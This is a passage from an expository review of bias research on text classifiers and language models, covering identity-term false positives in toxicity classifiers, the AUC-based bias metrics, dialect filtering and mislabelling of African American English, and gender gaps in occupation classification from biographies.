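| Balancing passages added | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.960 | 0.959 |

With about 50 terms, the sum for one classifier cannot exceed 50, so the published figures are probably totals over the ten training runs. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by an average of about 15 percentage points before balancing and about 11 afterwards.

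The control version received just as much new text but did slightly worse than the baseline, so the improvement came from the words in the balancing passages, not from the amount of text added. This is good evidence that the skewed association caused part of the problem. The repair hardly changed performance on ordinary comments.

But 71% of the measured difference remained, and the experiment does not show where it came from or how the skew arose. Label bias may have contributed, since adding harmless passages would lower a word's score even if some of the raters' labels were wrong. The repair also depended on someone thinking to put a word on the list.

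The harm from such errors depends on how a website uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues point out that a site that automatically removes high-scoring comments makes it harder to discuss topics that involve the word "gay". If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments with the word may appear sooner than others.

### Comparing scores instead of decisions

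Since many sites sort comments by score, or choose their own cutoff, researchers wanted a measure of bias that does not depend on one. AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Suppose a classifier gives eight comments these scores:

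| | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Mention group G | 0.65, 0.75 | 0.90, 0.95 |
| Other comments (the background) | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.80 |

Within each row, every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, so both rows have an AUC of 1. Yet no single cutoff separates toxic from harmless comments in both rows. A cutoff of 0.5 flags both harmless comments about G, while a cutoff of 0.85 misses both toxic comments in the background row.

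Dixon and colleagues proposed the pinned AUC to detect this. It is the AUC for a mixture of equal numbers of comments from the group and from the full dataset. If we treat the background row as the full dataset for simplicity, the example has 16 pairs of a toxic and a harmless comment, and the toxic comment scores higher in 14 of them. In the other two, the toxic comment at 0.60 scores lower than a harmless comment about G. The pinned AUC is therefore 14/16, or about 0.88.

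The pinned AUC also depends on how many of the group's comments are toxic. Suppose the example is doubled to eight comments about G and eight others, with the same scores and the background still half toxic. The pinned AUC is 0.93 if six of the eight comments about G are toxic but 0.80 if only two are, even though the classifier is equally biased in both cases. In real discussions, comments about frequently attacked groups are more often toxic, so the pinned AUC tends to understate bias for the groups most likely to suffer from it.

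In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and other members of the same team demonstrated the flaw using the first version of Jigsaw's Perspective API, an online service that scores the toxicity of text. They deleted half of the harmless template sentences containing "gay" from the test, and the pinned AUC for the word rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the classifier was the same.

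A companion paper, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), replaced the pinned AUC with three AUCs. In the names of these AUCs, "positive" means toxic and "negative" means harmless.

| Metric | Comments compared | Value in the example | A low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Toxic and harmless comments about the group | 1.00 | The classifier understands text about the group poorly |
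| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Toxic background comments and harmless comments about the group | 0.50 | False positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Harmless background comments and toxic comments about the group | 1.00 | Missed abuse of the group |

Each metric compares only one kind of pair, so the proportion of toxic comments does not affect it. The BPSN AUC stays at 0.50 in all three versions of the example.

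On the template sentences, the first version of Perspective had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 for "homosexual" but a BPSN AUC of 0.43. It separated toxic from harmless sentences well when both contained the word, but more often than not it gave a harmless sentence with the word a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it. Jigsaw had added harmless examples for the sixth version, as in the experiment, and the BPSN AUC had by then risen to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay".

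These metrics still miss score increases too small to rank harmless comments above toxic ones. To detect them, Borkan and colleagues offer the average equality gap, which compares scores for comments about a group with scores for background comments, separately for harmless and toxic comments. On the templates, harmless sentences with "queer" outscored harmless background sentences about 78% of the time in the first version and 88% in the sixth, where 50% would be neutral. The BPSN AUC for the word was still 0.98 or higher in both versions. A site with a strict cutoff could therefore remove harmless comments with "queer" more often than other harmless comments, despite the high AUC.

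### What template sentences miss

Templates make it easy to isolate the effect of a word, but few people write comments like "I am a [term] person, ask me anything". To test classifiers on real text, Borkan and colleagues released the Civil Comments data, 1.8 million comments from online news discussions with toxicity labels. For 450,000 of them, raters also recorded which identities were mentioned, including through phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a word list would miss. About 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned gay or lesbian people. Researchers have since used the data to test how much a group's share of the training text matters.

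Both versions of Perspective showed more bias on these comments than on the templates. Adding harmless examples reduced bias on comments under 100 characters, where the original skew was greatest, but made little difference across the whole collection. Scores did not improve even for short comments about Black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no examples. A developer who relied on the templates would have overestimated how much the added examples reduced bias.

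Real comments are more expensive to use because each needs a label and an auditor may have to pay for each query. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of queries by repeatedly choosing the comments that would best narrow the range of possible AUC gaps between groups. On Civil Comments, they estimated the gap to within 0.02 with an average of 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for ordinary stratified sampling. However, they had deliberately given the tested classifier a large bias, and a small gap may be harder to estimate.

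The effect of an identity word is also harder to isolate in real comments than in templates. If comments about one group contain more sarcasm or more slurs quoted by their victims, a classifier may make more errors on them without reacting to the identity word. An auditor who finds a gap in error rates between groups in real comments can use templates to check whether the word itself causes it.

### Identity words in newer systems

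Other companies' products had the same flaw years after Dixon and colleagues described it. In 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). In sentences from the original templates, they replaced terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score in every service. "Gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for "LGBTQ+".

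On a sample of Civil Comments in which half the comments were toxic, the false positive rate was 58% for Google's general text-moderation service, 20% for Microsoft's, 17% for OpenAI's, 7.5% for Amazon's and 3.3% for Perspective. The comparison favours Perspective, because Jigsaw built both Perspective and the dataset and used the same rating guidelines for both. Perspective's caution also meant that it missed 75% of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, a collection of mostly implicit hate speech without slurs.

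Many platforms now use large language models for moderation and give them the rules as written instructions. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current models on 421 templates from HateCheck, a public set of test sentences, filling each template with the names of seven groups. The models' false positive rates seemed to differ between groups in the full test set, but most of these differences disappeared when the paper compared identical sentences. The apparent gaps came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

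Wang and Song found a clearer disparity in missed abuse. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and the gap for DeepSeek Flash was 4.4 points. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as harmless, but classified the sentence as hateful when it named any other group. Its explanations for such decisions usually described the remark as personal dislike. A definition of hate speech that explicitly included sex did not close the gap. The disparity could come from any stage of training, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision.

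These results suggest that the crude "I am a gay man" error has become rare in the best current models, at least on simple sentences. But only 96 of the templates were harmless, and HateCheck has been public since 2021, so it may have been in the models' training data.

Reclaimed slurs remain hard to moderate because the same word can be an insult from an outsider and a sign of friendship within the group. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts that members of the affected communities had judged. The models' agreement with these judgments, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 and was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. WildGuard, a model built to screen requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use.

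The test was harder for the software than for the annotators because they assumed that each post's author belonged to the group, whereas a moderation model usually has only the text. When Chance and Chang changed ShieldGemma's instructions to allow reclaimed language, it flagged fewer reclaimed uses but also became more lenient towards real insults. Most of the tested models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

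Identity words can also affect what a chatbot will discuss. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* examined three guardrails, programs that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38% of sentences from the web that mentioned transgender people and 22% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68% and 44%, and MD-Judge flagged 48% and 33%.

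These rates overstate how often the guardrails would flag ordinary text, because every sentence in the comparison had already triggered at least one filter for training data. The sentences about the two groups also differed in content, so the word "transgender" may not explain the whole gap. Even so, many of the guardrails' decisions look mistaken. Two linguistics students who reviewed a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 91% of those that a guardrail had flagged.

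*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model Meta released in 2024, refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12% of those that mentioned Latino people. These prompts differed in more than the group's name, so measuring the effect of the name alone would require a template test.

### The end of the Perspective API

Perspective will shut down on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and reduced demand for a standalone tool, and offers customers no help moving to another service. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day.

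Perspective API's influence will outlast the service because researchers used its scores to build other systems. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) identified 241 papers that used or studied the service, including 29 that used it to filter text for language models. Such filters disproportionately remove text about LGBTQIA+ people and text in African American English. A model trained on the remaining text has fewer harmless examples of both to learn from. Researchers often used Perspective again to grade the model's output, but this is unlikely to reveal errors that the filter and the grader share.

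Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data from three public competitions organised by Jigsaw. Its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. A site that replaces Perspective with Detoxify may therefore keep some of the same errors, and should test for them on its own comments.

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without announcing every change. When researchers rescored a popular collection of prompts with a later version, the number rated toxic fell by 49%. Results from different years are therefore hard to compare. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which will allow some comparisons with newer systems. But unless Jigsaw releases the models, nobody will be able to test how swapping an identity word in a new sentence changes Perspective's score.

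## African American English: text that is filtered out or mislabelled

A comment can reveal its author's group without containing any identity word, because groups differ in how they write. Many but not all African Americans speak African American English (AAE), as do some other people. This dialect has its own grammatical rules. For example, speakers can omit "is" ("he woke"), use "be" for habitual actions ("he be driving") and use "finna" for something about to happen. Software can reject or penalise text in AAE at every stage, from the collection of web pages to the finished chatbot.

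To study this, researchers have to recognise the dialect in text by unknown authors. Most use a detector introduced in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). Its developers matched tweets with known locations to US census data on the racial make-up of each neighbourhood. They then trained a statistical model to learn which words were typical of users from areas with many Black, White, Hispanic or Asian residents. Given a new text, the model estimates what proportion of it matches each group's vocabulary. Researchers usually call a tweet Black-aligned or White-aligned if that proportion is above 80%.

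### Language identifiers

People who collect English text need a language identifier, a program that detects which text is English. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, tested four identifiers on 20,000 tweets, half Black-aligned and half White-aligned. Hand inspection of several hundred tweets suggested that nearly all were in English, so they measured each identifier's accuracy as the share of all tweets it classified as English. Short texts are harder to identify, so they compared only tweets of similar length.

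| Identifier | Up to 5 words: Black-aligned | Up to 5 words: White-aligned | Over 15 words: Black-aligned | Over 15 words: White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0% | 70.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| IBM Watson | 62.8% | 77.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6% | 94.2% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Twitter | 54.0% | 73.7% | 98.5% | 95.1% |

The shortest tweets made up 41.7% of all Black-aligned tweets in the full collection. An analyst who studied opinions in very short tweets and kept only those that Twitter identified as English would undercount Black-aligned opinions by 27% relative to White-aligned ones (1 − 54.0/73.7). Some tweets were also misclassified with very high confidence. For example, the open-source program langid.py classified "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence.

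For tweets of more than 15 words, the gaps were small, and Twitter's identifier did slightly better on the Black-aligned ones. Web pages are usually even longer, so language identification probably removes a smaller share of the dialect from a web corpus than from a collection of tweets. However, some corpora are filtered with a stricter threshold than this experiment used. C4, the pretraining corpus made from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, includes a page only if a language identifier assigns at least a 99% probability that it is English.

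### Blocklists and quality filters

C4's developers also discarded every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words. The list came from a search engine, which had used it to keep those words out of its autocompleted queries. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist, assigning each page to the dialect to which the detector gave the highest probability. The blocklist removed 42% of AAE pages and 32% of Hispanic-aligned pages, but only 6.2% of White-aligned pages. It was also a poor filter for its purpose, since only 31% of a sample of 100,000 removed pages fell into largely sexual topic groups, and other groups concerned medicine, law and politics.

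But AAE was rare even before this step. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) counted 447,032 AAE pages in the version of C4 without the blocklist and 280,604 in the version with it. The blocklist reduced the dialect's share of pages from 0.11% to about 0.07%. Deas and colleagues suspect the share was already low because of the choice of sources, since everyday speech in the dialect seldom appears online as text.

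They found the dialect in a similarly tiny share of documents in the other corpora they examined, from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, to 0.18% in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. A proportionate share is hard to estimate because many African Americans write web pages in standard English and the corpora include English from all over the world.

Many developers now filter text with "quality" classifiers, either instead of word lists or alongside them. The filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web pages, and it favoured pages that resembled the first group. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. Articles from schools in richer, more urban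 and better-educated areas scored higher.

Each of these effects was small. On a scale from 0 to 100, a doubling of local home values was associated with a one-point increase in score, and all the school and neighbourhood characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Topic mattered more, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than pieces about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points. The filter did not distinguish reliable from unreliable news outlets, so it seems to have measured resemblance to professional prose rather than accuracy.

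That analysis concerned wealth, education and location, not dialect. Deas and colleagues tested dialect directly by running 16 newer filters on web text from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove Black-aligned text than White-aligned text. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good writing, so a formal reference text does not always disadvantage the dialect.

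This evidence has a serious problem, however, because the detector was trained on tweets and its confidence was a poor guide to whether a web page contained AAE. Three AAE speakers with training in linguistics checked a sample of the C4 pages that the detector had selected. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the pages it gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23.0% of those it gave more than 90%. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

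The filter test used only texts that the detector scored at 80% or higher for AAE. If RedPajama-v2 resembles C4 in this respect, most of those texts were not AAE, and the filters may often have been right to reject them. The same doubt applies to the 42% removal rate for C4's blocklist. More convincing evidence that the blocklist removes real AAE comes from a separate program that looked for grammatical features of the dialect, such as the omission of "is". All of these features became less frequent after the blocklist was applied.

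The surviving text is also a poor sample of the dialect. The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 pages in which they found AAE features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to have a human author, and others were advertisements or forum posts that exaggerated the dialect. About 12% of the pages that the detector selected from C4 shared long phrases with hip-hop lyrics. Doubling the dialect's share by collecting more pages of the same kind would give the model more imitations and lyrics, but few more examples of how people ordinarily talk.

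### Hate-speech data: plenty of text, doubtful labels

In hate-speech detection, mislabelling of AAE text is a bigger problem than a shortage of it. For *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets. They then ran the classifiers on new tweets by users whose writing was mostly Black-aligned or mostly White-aligned. All five classifiers flagged Black-aligned tweets more often than White-aligned ones for at least one kind of abuse.

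The gap was widest for the classifier trained on a dataset of 24,783 tweets that Davidson had published with other co-authors in 2017. That classifier labelled 17.3% of Black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of White-aligned ones. Yet AAE is over-represented in this dataset, because its creators searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced dictionary of hate speech, and terms common in AAE brought in a disproportionate number of tweets.

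These percentages are not error rates, because the new tweets had no labels and the two groups of users may have differed in how often they were actually abusive. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) measured errors on labelled test tweets from the same dataset and from a larger one (Founta and others, 2018).

| Training data | Accuracy, AAE | Accuracy, White-aligned | False positive rate, AAE | False positive rate, White-aligned |
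|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson dataset ("offensive") | 94.3% | 87.5% | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta dataset ("abusive") | 81.4% | 82.7% | 26.0% | 4.5% |

With the Davidson data, the classifier was more accurate on AAE than on White-aligned English, yet it called nearly half of the inoffensive AAE tweets offensive. Both figures can be true only if at least about 88% of the AAE test tweets carried the label "offensive", so the classifier could be right about most of them by almost always choosing that label. The opposite error was more common for White-aligned tweets. With the Founta data, the classifier labelled 30.5% of problematic White-aligned tweets normal, compared with 4.2% of problematic AAE tweets.

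Even these false positive rates may be too low, because if an annotator and the classifier both mistook a friendly tweet for an insult, the error counts as a correct classification. Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%, although AAE speakers understand the first sentence as harmless.

Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on the labels. They asked separate groups of crowd workers to judge 1,351 tweets, with five judgements per tweet from each group. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw the detector's estimate of its dialect, and a third saw the tweet with the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet said that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of cases, compared with 33.1% for those who saw the dialect estimate and 30.1% for those who saw the author's likely race.

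The instructions also told the informed workers that some words are usually less toxic when minority speakers use them, so a few may simply have followed the hint. When Sap and colleagues asked whether the tweet offended the workers personally, only information about race made a significant difference. The experiment does not establish which tweets were offensive. But every group rated the same tweets, so the fall in offensiveness ratings must have come from what the annotators knew, not from the amount or content of the text.

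Collecting more text with the same kind of labels would therefore not help, as in the invented example of comments about group B. If uninformed annotators call 425 of every 1,000 AAE tweets offensive and informed annotators would call 331 offensive, then 94 of every 1,000 labels are doubtful, however many tweets a developer collects. The developer would do better to have informed annotators relabel the existing tweets.

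Choosing annotators with more expertise may not be enough. One of Davidson and colleagues' five datasets had labels from feminist and anti-racism activists, and the classifier trained on it still flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as White-aligned ones. Annotators' personal attitudes matter too. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared people's toxicity ratings with their beliefs. According to the overview *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

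*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) argues that a classifier could learn to associate AAE with abuse even from perfect labels. Keyword searches make this likely, because they collect the AAE tweets that contain strong language and miss most ordinary ones. The Davidson dataset has plenty of AAE, but very little of it is labelled harmless, as with the Wikipedia comments containing "gay". Adding carefully labelled AAE tweets would address this shortage if they were chosen at random rather than by another keyword search.

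### From dialect to race

The evidence above concerns a way of writing, and a dialect detector may be an inaccurate proxy for race. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, calls recognising dialect from text "tricky and contended". A language identifier that rejects AAE fails the people who write it, whatever their race, but a claim that moderation software treats African Americans worse needs evidence about African Americans.

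Sap and colleagues applied their classifiers to 5.4 million tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey. The classifier trained on the Davidson data gave tweets by African Americans an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by White people, a ratio of 1.5. When they used a dialect detector to divide another collection of tweets, the ratio was 2.1.

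The gap is smaller by race than by dialect, as one would expect if the classifier reacts to AAE and many African Americans often tweet in standard English. The detector's estimates had a correlation of only 0.21 with self-reported race, so the detector is a weak proxy for race and may exaggerate the racial gap. However, a gap remains when race is self-reported. The survey included only 374 African Americans, and nobody had labelled their tweets, so differences in content could account for part of the remaining gap.

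Davidson and colleagues raise the concern that the detector may recognise AAE by the same words that annotators find offensive, so a few swear words could create the whole correlation between dialect and toxicity. Sap and colleagues checked this by removing the tweets that contained a given word, for each word in turn, and recalculating the correlations. Nearly all of them barely changed. The exception was the correlation between AAE and the label "hateful" in the Founta data, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when tweets containing a reclaimed racial slur were removed. Removing the same tweets slightly strengthened the correlation between AAE and the label "abusive".

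### Matched-guise tests of language models

One way to separate dialect from content is to compare two versions of the same message. Sociolinguists have long played people recordings in different dialects and asked what the speakers are like, a method called the matched-guise technique. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted it to language models. They took 2,019 AAE tweets with translations into standard American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy", and put each version into a prompt like "a person who says [text] tends to be". They then measured how probable the model considered various next words. The association of a word x with the dialect is the average over the pairs of

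log [ P(x | AAE version) / P(x | standard version) ]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 3% after the AAE version and 2% after the standard one, the ratio is 1.5 and its logarithm is positive, so the model associates laziness more with AAE. The prompt never mentions race. A second set of tests used AAE and standard tweets that did not match in meaning. This comparison is less controlled but closer to real use, and it gave similar results.

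Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models released between 2019 and 2023, including GPT-2 and GPT-4. The words that the older models associated most strongly with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the most common stereotypes of African Americans in a 1933 American survey. When prompts named African Americans explicitly, the models' answers were much more favourable. The pattern was weaker for texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and for texts with random errors, so a general bias against non-standard writing cannot fully explain it.

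The researchers also asked the models to match speakers with 84 occupations. The average association was slightly negative (−0.046), so the models were on average a little less likely to match a job with an AAE speaker than with a speaker of standard English. The jobs least associated with AAE included professor, psychologist and economist, and those most associated with it included cook, guard and singer. Jobs more strongly associated with AAE tended to have lower prestige, although the association explained only 19% of the variation in prestige. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of AAE speakers and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. No court or employer makes decisions this way, but some employers use software to analyse applicants' social-media posts.

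Larger models predicted AAE text better and showed less prejudice when a prompt named African Americans, but they showed more prejudice against the dialect. This counts against a simple shortage of AAE data as the cause, because models that predicted the dialect better should then have shown less prejudice against it. Hofmann and colleagues suspect that the models learned the prejudice from web text, which includes parodies of the dialect, but they did not test this by changing the training data.

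Human-feedback training, in which people's ratings shape a model's answers, also left the dialect prejudice in place. The researchers compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. When the prompt named African Americans, the favourability of the stereotypes about them rose from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. For the dialect, it changed only from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A single pair of models is weak evidence about human feedback in general.

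Post-training can also introduce a bias against the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes a study of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during this stage. The models were about 4% less accurate on average with AAE-aligned texts and often gave the standard English version a higher score. Training on such scores could teach a chatbot to avoid the dialect, however much of it the pretraining corpus contained.

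*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to test three models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. Given one tweet at a time, they rated the standard versions more favourably on nearly every trait, but most of the differences were small to moderate. The largest were in ratings of how articulate, coherent and sophisticated the tweets were. Some of this may reflect formality rather than prejudice against the author, since a polished translation of an informal tweet can sound more sophisticated.

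The gap generally widened when a model saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size grew by 52%. The effect was weaker in other versions of Llama, so it may depend on the model. This matters when a model compares people directly, as in ranking job applicants. A developer who tested a ranking tool on one text at a time could miss much of the bias.

Kondapally and colleagues also report that naming the dialect made the side-by-side bias worse in two of the three models, and they present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. But the two experiments tested different things. Hofmann and colleagues named African Americans in their prompts, while Kondapally and colleagues stated only that a tweet was in African American or standard English. A model may have learned to avoid insulting a racial group without learning to treat the group's dialect as equal.

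Finally, the team tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning Llama to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard version. This reduced the gap for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but widened it for others, including intelligence. The results were just as mixed when the model compared the two versions side by side.

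## Guessing occupations from biographies: how a gender gap grows

Recruiting software often has to infer people's occupations, because many personal websites don't state them in a form a program can read. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov et al., 2019) introduced a widely used test of whether such software identifies the same occupation equally well for women and men.

### The biographies and the classifiers

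The researchers searched 16 snapshots of Common Crawl from 2014 to 2018 for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They kept the 28 most frequent occupations and removed duplicates, which left 397,340 English biographies, ranging from 1,406 for rappers to 118,400 for professors. They took the correct occupation from the opening sentence and the person's gender from the pronouns "he" or "she". The classifiers had to guess the occupation from the rest of the text. Label bias is less of a worry here than in comment moderation, because the correct answers come from the biographies themselves and not from annotators' judgements.

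The team represented the text in three ways. A bag of words records only which words occur. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts, and the researchers averaged these lists over each biography. The third method, a recurrent neural network, processes the words in order and gives each an attention weight, which determines how much the word contributes to the result.

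They trained each classifier once on the full text and once on "scrubbed" text, from which they had deleted the person's first name and 11 words such as "she", "his" and "Mr". They then calculated the TPR gap for each occupation:

gap = TPR of women − TPR of men

The true positive rate (TPR) for female surgeons, for example, is the share whom the classifier labels as surgeons. The bag-of-words classifier correctly labelled 54.5% of female surgeons and 71% of male surgeons, a gap of −16.5 percentage points.

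Women tended to have the lower TPR in occupations with few women, and men in occupations with few men. The table gives the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The last column comes from a test in which the researchers removed first names and swapped other gender words, such as "she" and "he".

| Text representation | Correlation, full text | Correlation, scrubbed text | Predictions changed by the swap |
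|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

A skewed association can produce this pattern even if the classifier uses its evidence well. Suppose nurses and surgeons are equally common, and the other words in a biography fit both equally well. Women make up about 91% of the nurses in the dataset and 15% of the surgeons. The word "she" therefore makes "nurse" about six times as likely as "surgeon", while "he" makes "surgeon" about nine times as likely as "nurse". Using the pronoun raises average accuracy, but a female surgeon then needs a biography more typical of surgeons than a male surgeon does to be labeled correctly.

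The swap test confirmed that the gender words affected some predictions. The bag-of-words classifier recognised some female rappers only after the swap, and it had originally classified 14.7% of these women as models. It made similar errors about men, such as classifying male paralegals as attorneys.

### How a gap compounds

If a recruiter used such a classifier to find surgeons, women would form a smaller share of the surgeons it found than of all surgeons. Let p be the share of women in an occupation with N members. The classifier correctly recognises N × p × TPR(women) women and N × (1 − p) × TPR(men) men, so the share of women among its true positives is

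p × TPR(women) / [p × TPR(women) + (1 − p) × TPR(men)]

The denominator is the TPR for the whole occupation, which is the average of the two groups' rates weighted by group size. If women have the lower TPR, their rate is below this average, so the formula multiplies p by a number less than 1 and gives a result smaller than p.

Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. For every 1,000 surgeons, the classifier recognised about 80 of the 146 women and about 606 of the 854 men. Women therefore made up 11.6% of the true positives (80/686).

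Repeating the process makes the imbalance worse. Each round multiplies the ratio of women to men by TPR(women)/TPR(men), which is 0.77 for surgeons. If these rates stayed the same, women's share would fall to 9.2% after a second round and 7.2% after a third. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds and assumed that the gap between the rates would widen as women became rarer, which the pattern across occupations suggests.

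These simulations show what could happen under strong assumptions. Each new pool of candidates contained only people whom the classifier recognised in the previous round, with no newcomers from training programmes or other employers. Another assumption was that an occupation that lost women would develop the same gap as occupations that already had few. The formula does not depend on these assumptions, but it covers only true positives. A recruiter would also see people whom the classifier wrongly labelled as surgeons, and the share of women among them could be higher or lower.

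Public biographies also differ from job applications. Their subjects differ from the workforce as a whole, and someone else may have written the text. The classifier predicts a person's current occupation, not how well they would do a job. Sorting people by "he" and "she" leaves out anyone who uses other pronouns, as De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge.

Some gaps are also based on very few people. *How optimal transport can tackle gender biases in multi-class neural-network classifiers* (2023) had fewer than 100 female DJs and fewer than 100 male paralegals in its training data, so it corrected the gaps only for surgeons and models.

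### Why deleting names and pronouns is not enough

Scrubbing reduced the gaps and left accuracy roughly unchanged. But substantial gaps remained in some occupations, because the rest of the text still contained information about gender. To measure how much, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new classifiers to guess gender from scrubbed biographies, using equal numbers of women and men from each of 21 occupations. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

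When guessing gender, the network gave the most attention to the words "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The occupation classifier gave "women" more attention when names and pronouns had been removed from its training text, which suggests that the word had become a proxy for them. Removing more words would not solve this, because a great many words are slightly more common in biographies of one gender.

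However, attention is indirect evidence. The network also attended to "women" in occupations with little or no gap. The word can also describe someone's work, as in "women's health", and men and women in the same occupation may specialise in different things. Some of the remaining gap could therefore reflect differences in the work men and women do.

Scrubbing only the training data can backfire. De-Arteaga and colleagues took a network trained on scrubbed text and gave it a biography that still contained "she". It put more attention weight on the pronoun than the network trained on full text did. "She" never appeared in its training data, but the pronoun's embedding resembled those of words the network had learned to use. A developer who scrubs the training text should therefore scrub new biographies in the same way.

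### Who benefits when the gap closes

An employer could close a TPR gap by accepting a lower score from women. Suppose five female surgeons have scores of 0.70, 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, with higher scores going to those whose biographies read more like men's. At a cutoff of 0.50, the classifier recognises two of them, a TPR of 40%. If the TPR for men is 60%, lowering the women's cutoff to 0.40 adds the third woman and closes the gap, but the classifier still misses the two whose biographies read least like men's.

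In *Social Norm Bias*, Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) looked for this pattern in the same dataset. They trained a model to estimate from a scrubbed biography the probability that its subject was a woman, and used the estimate to measure how closely the text followed feminine norms. They then checked whether more feminine biographies received higher or lower scores for the correct occupation among the women in each occupation. Finally, they correlated these results with each occupation's share of women. A high correlation means that women score better when their biographies are less feminine in male-dominated occupations and more feminine in female-dominated ones.

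With word embeddings, separate cutoffs for women and men reduced the TPR gap to zero but left this correlation at 0.85, the same as without correction. Changing a cutoff cannot change the order of scores within a group. Giving women and men equal weight in each occupation during training lowered the correlation only to 0.77. One method that adjusted the penalties for different errors during training lowered it to 0.59 and nearly closed the TPR gap, but its accuracy was 88%, compared with 97% for separate cutoffs.

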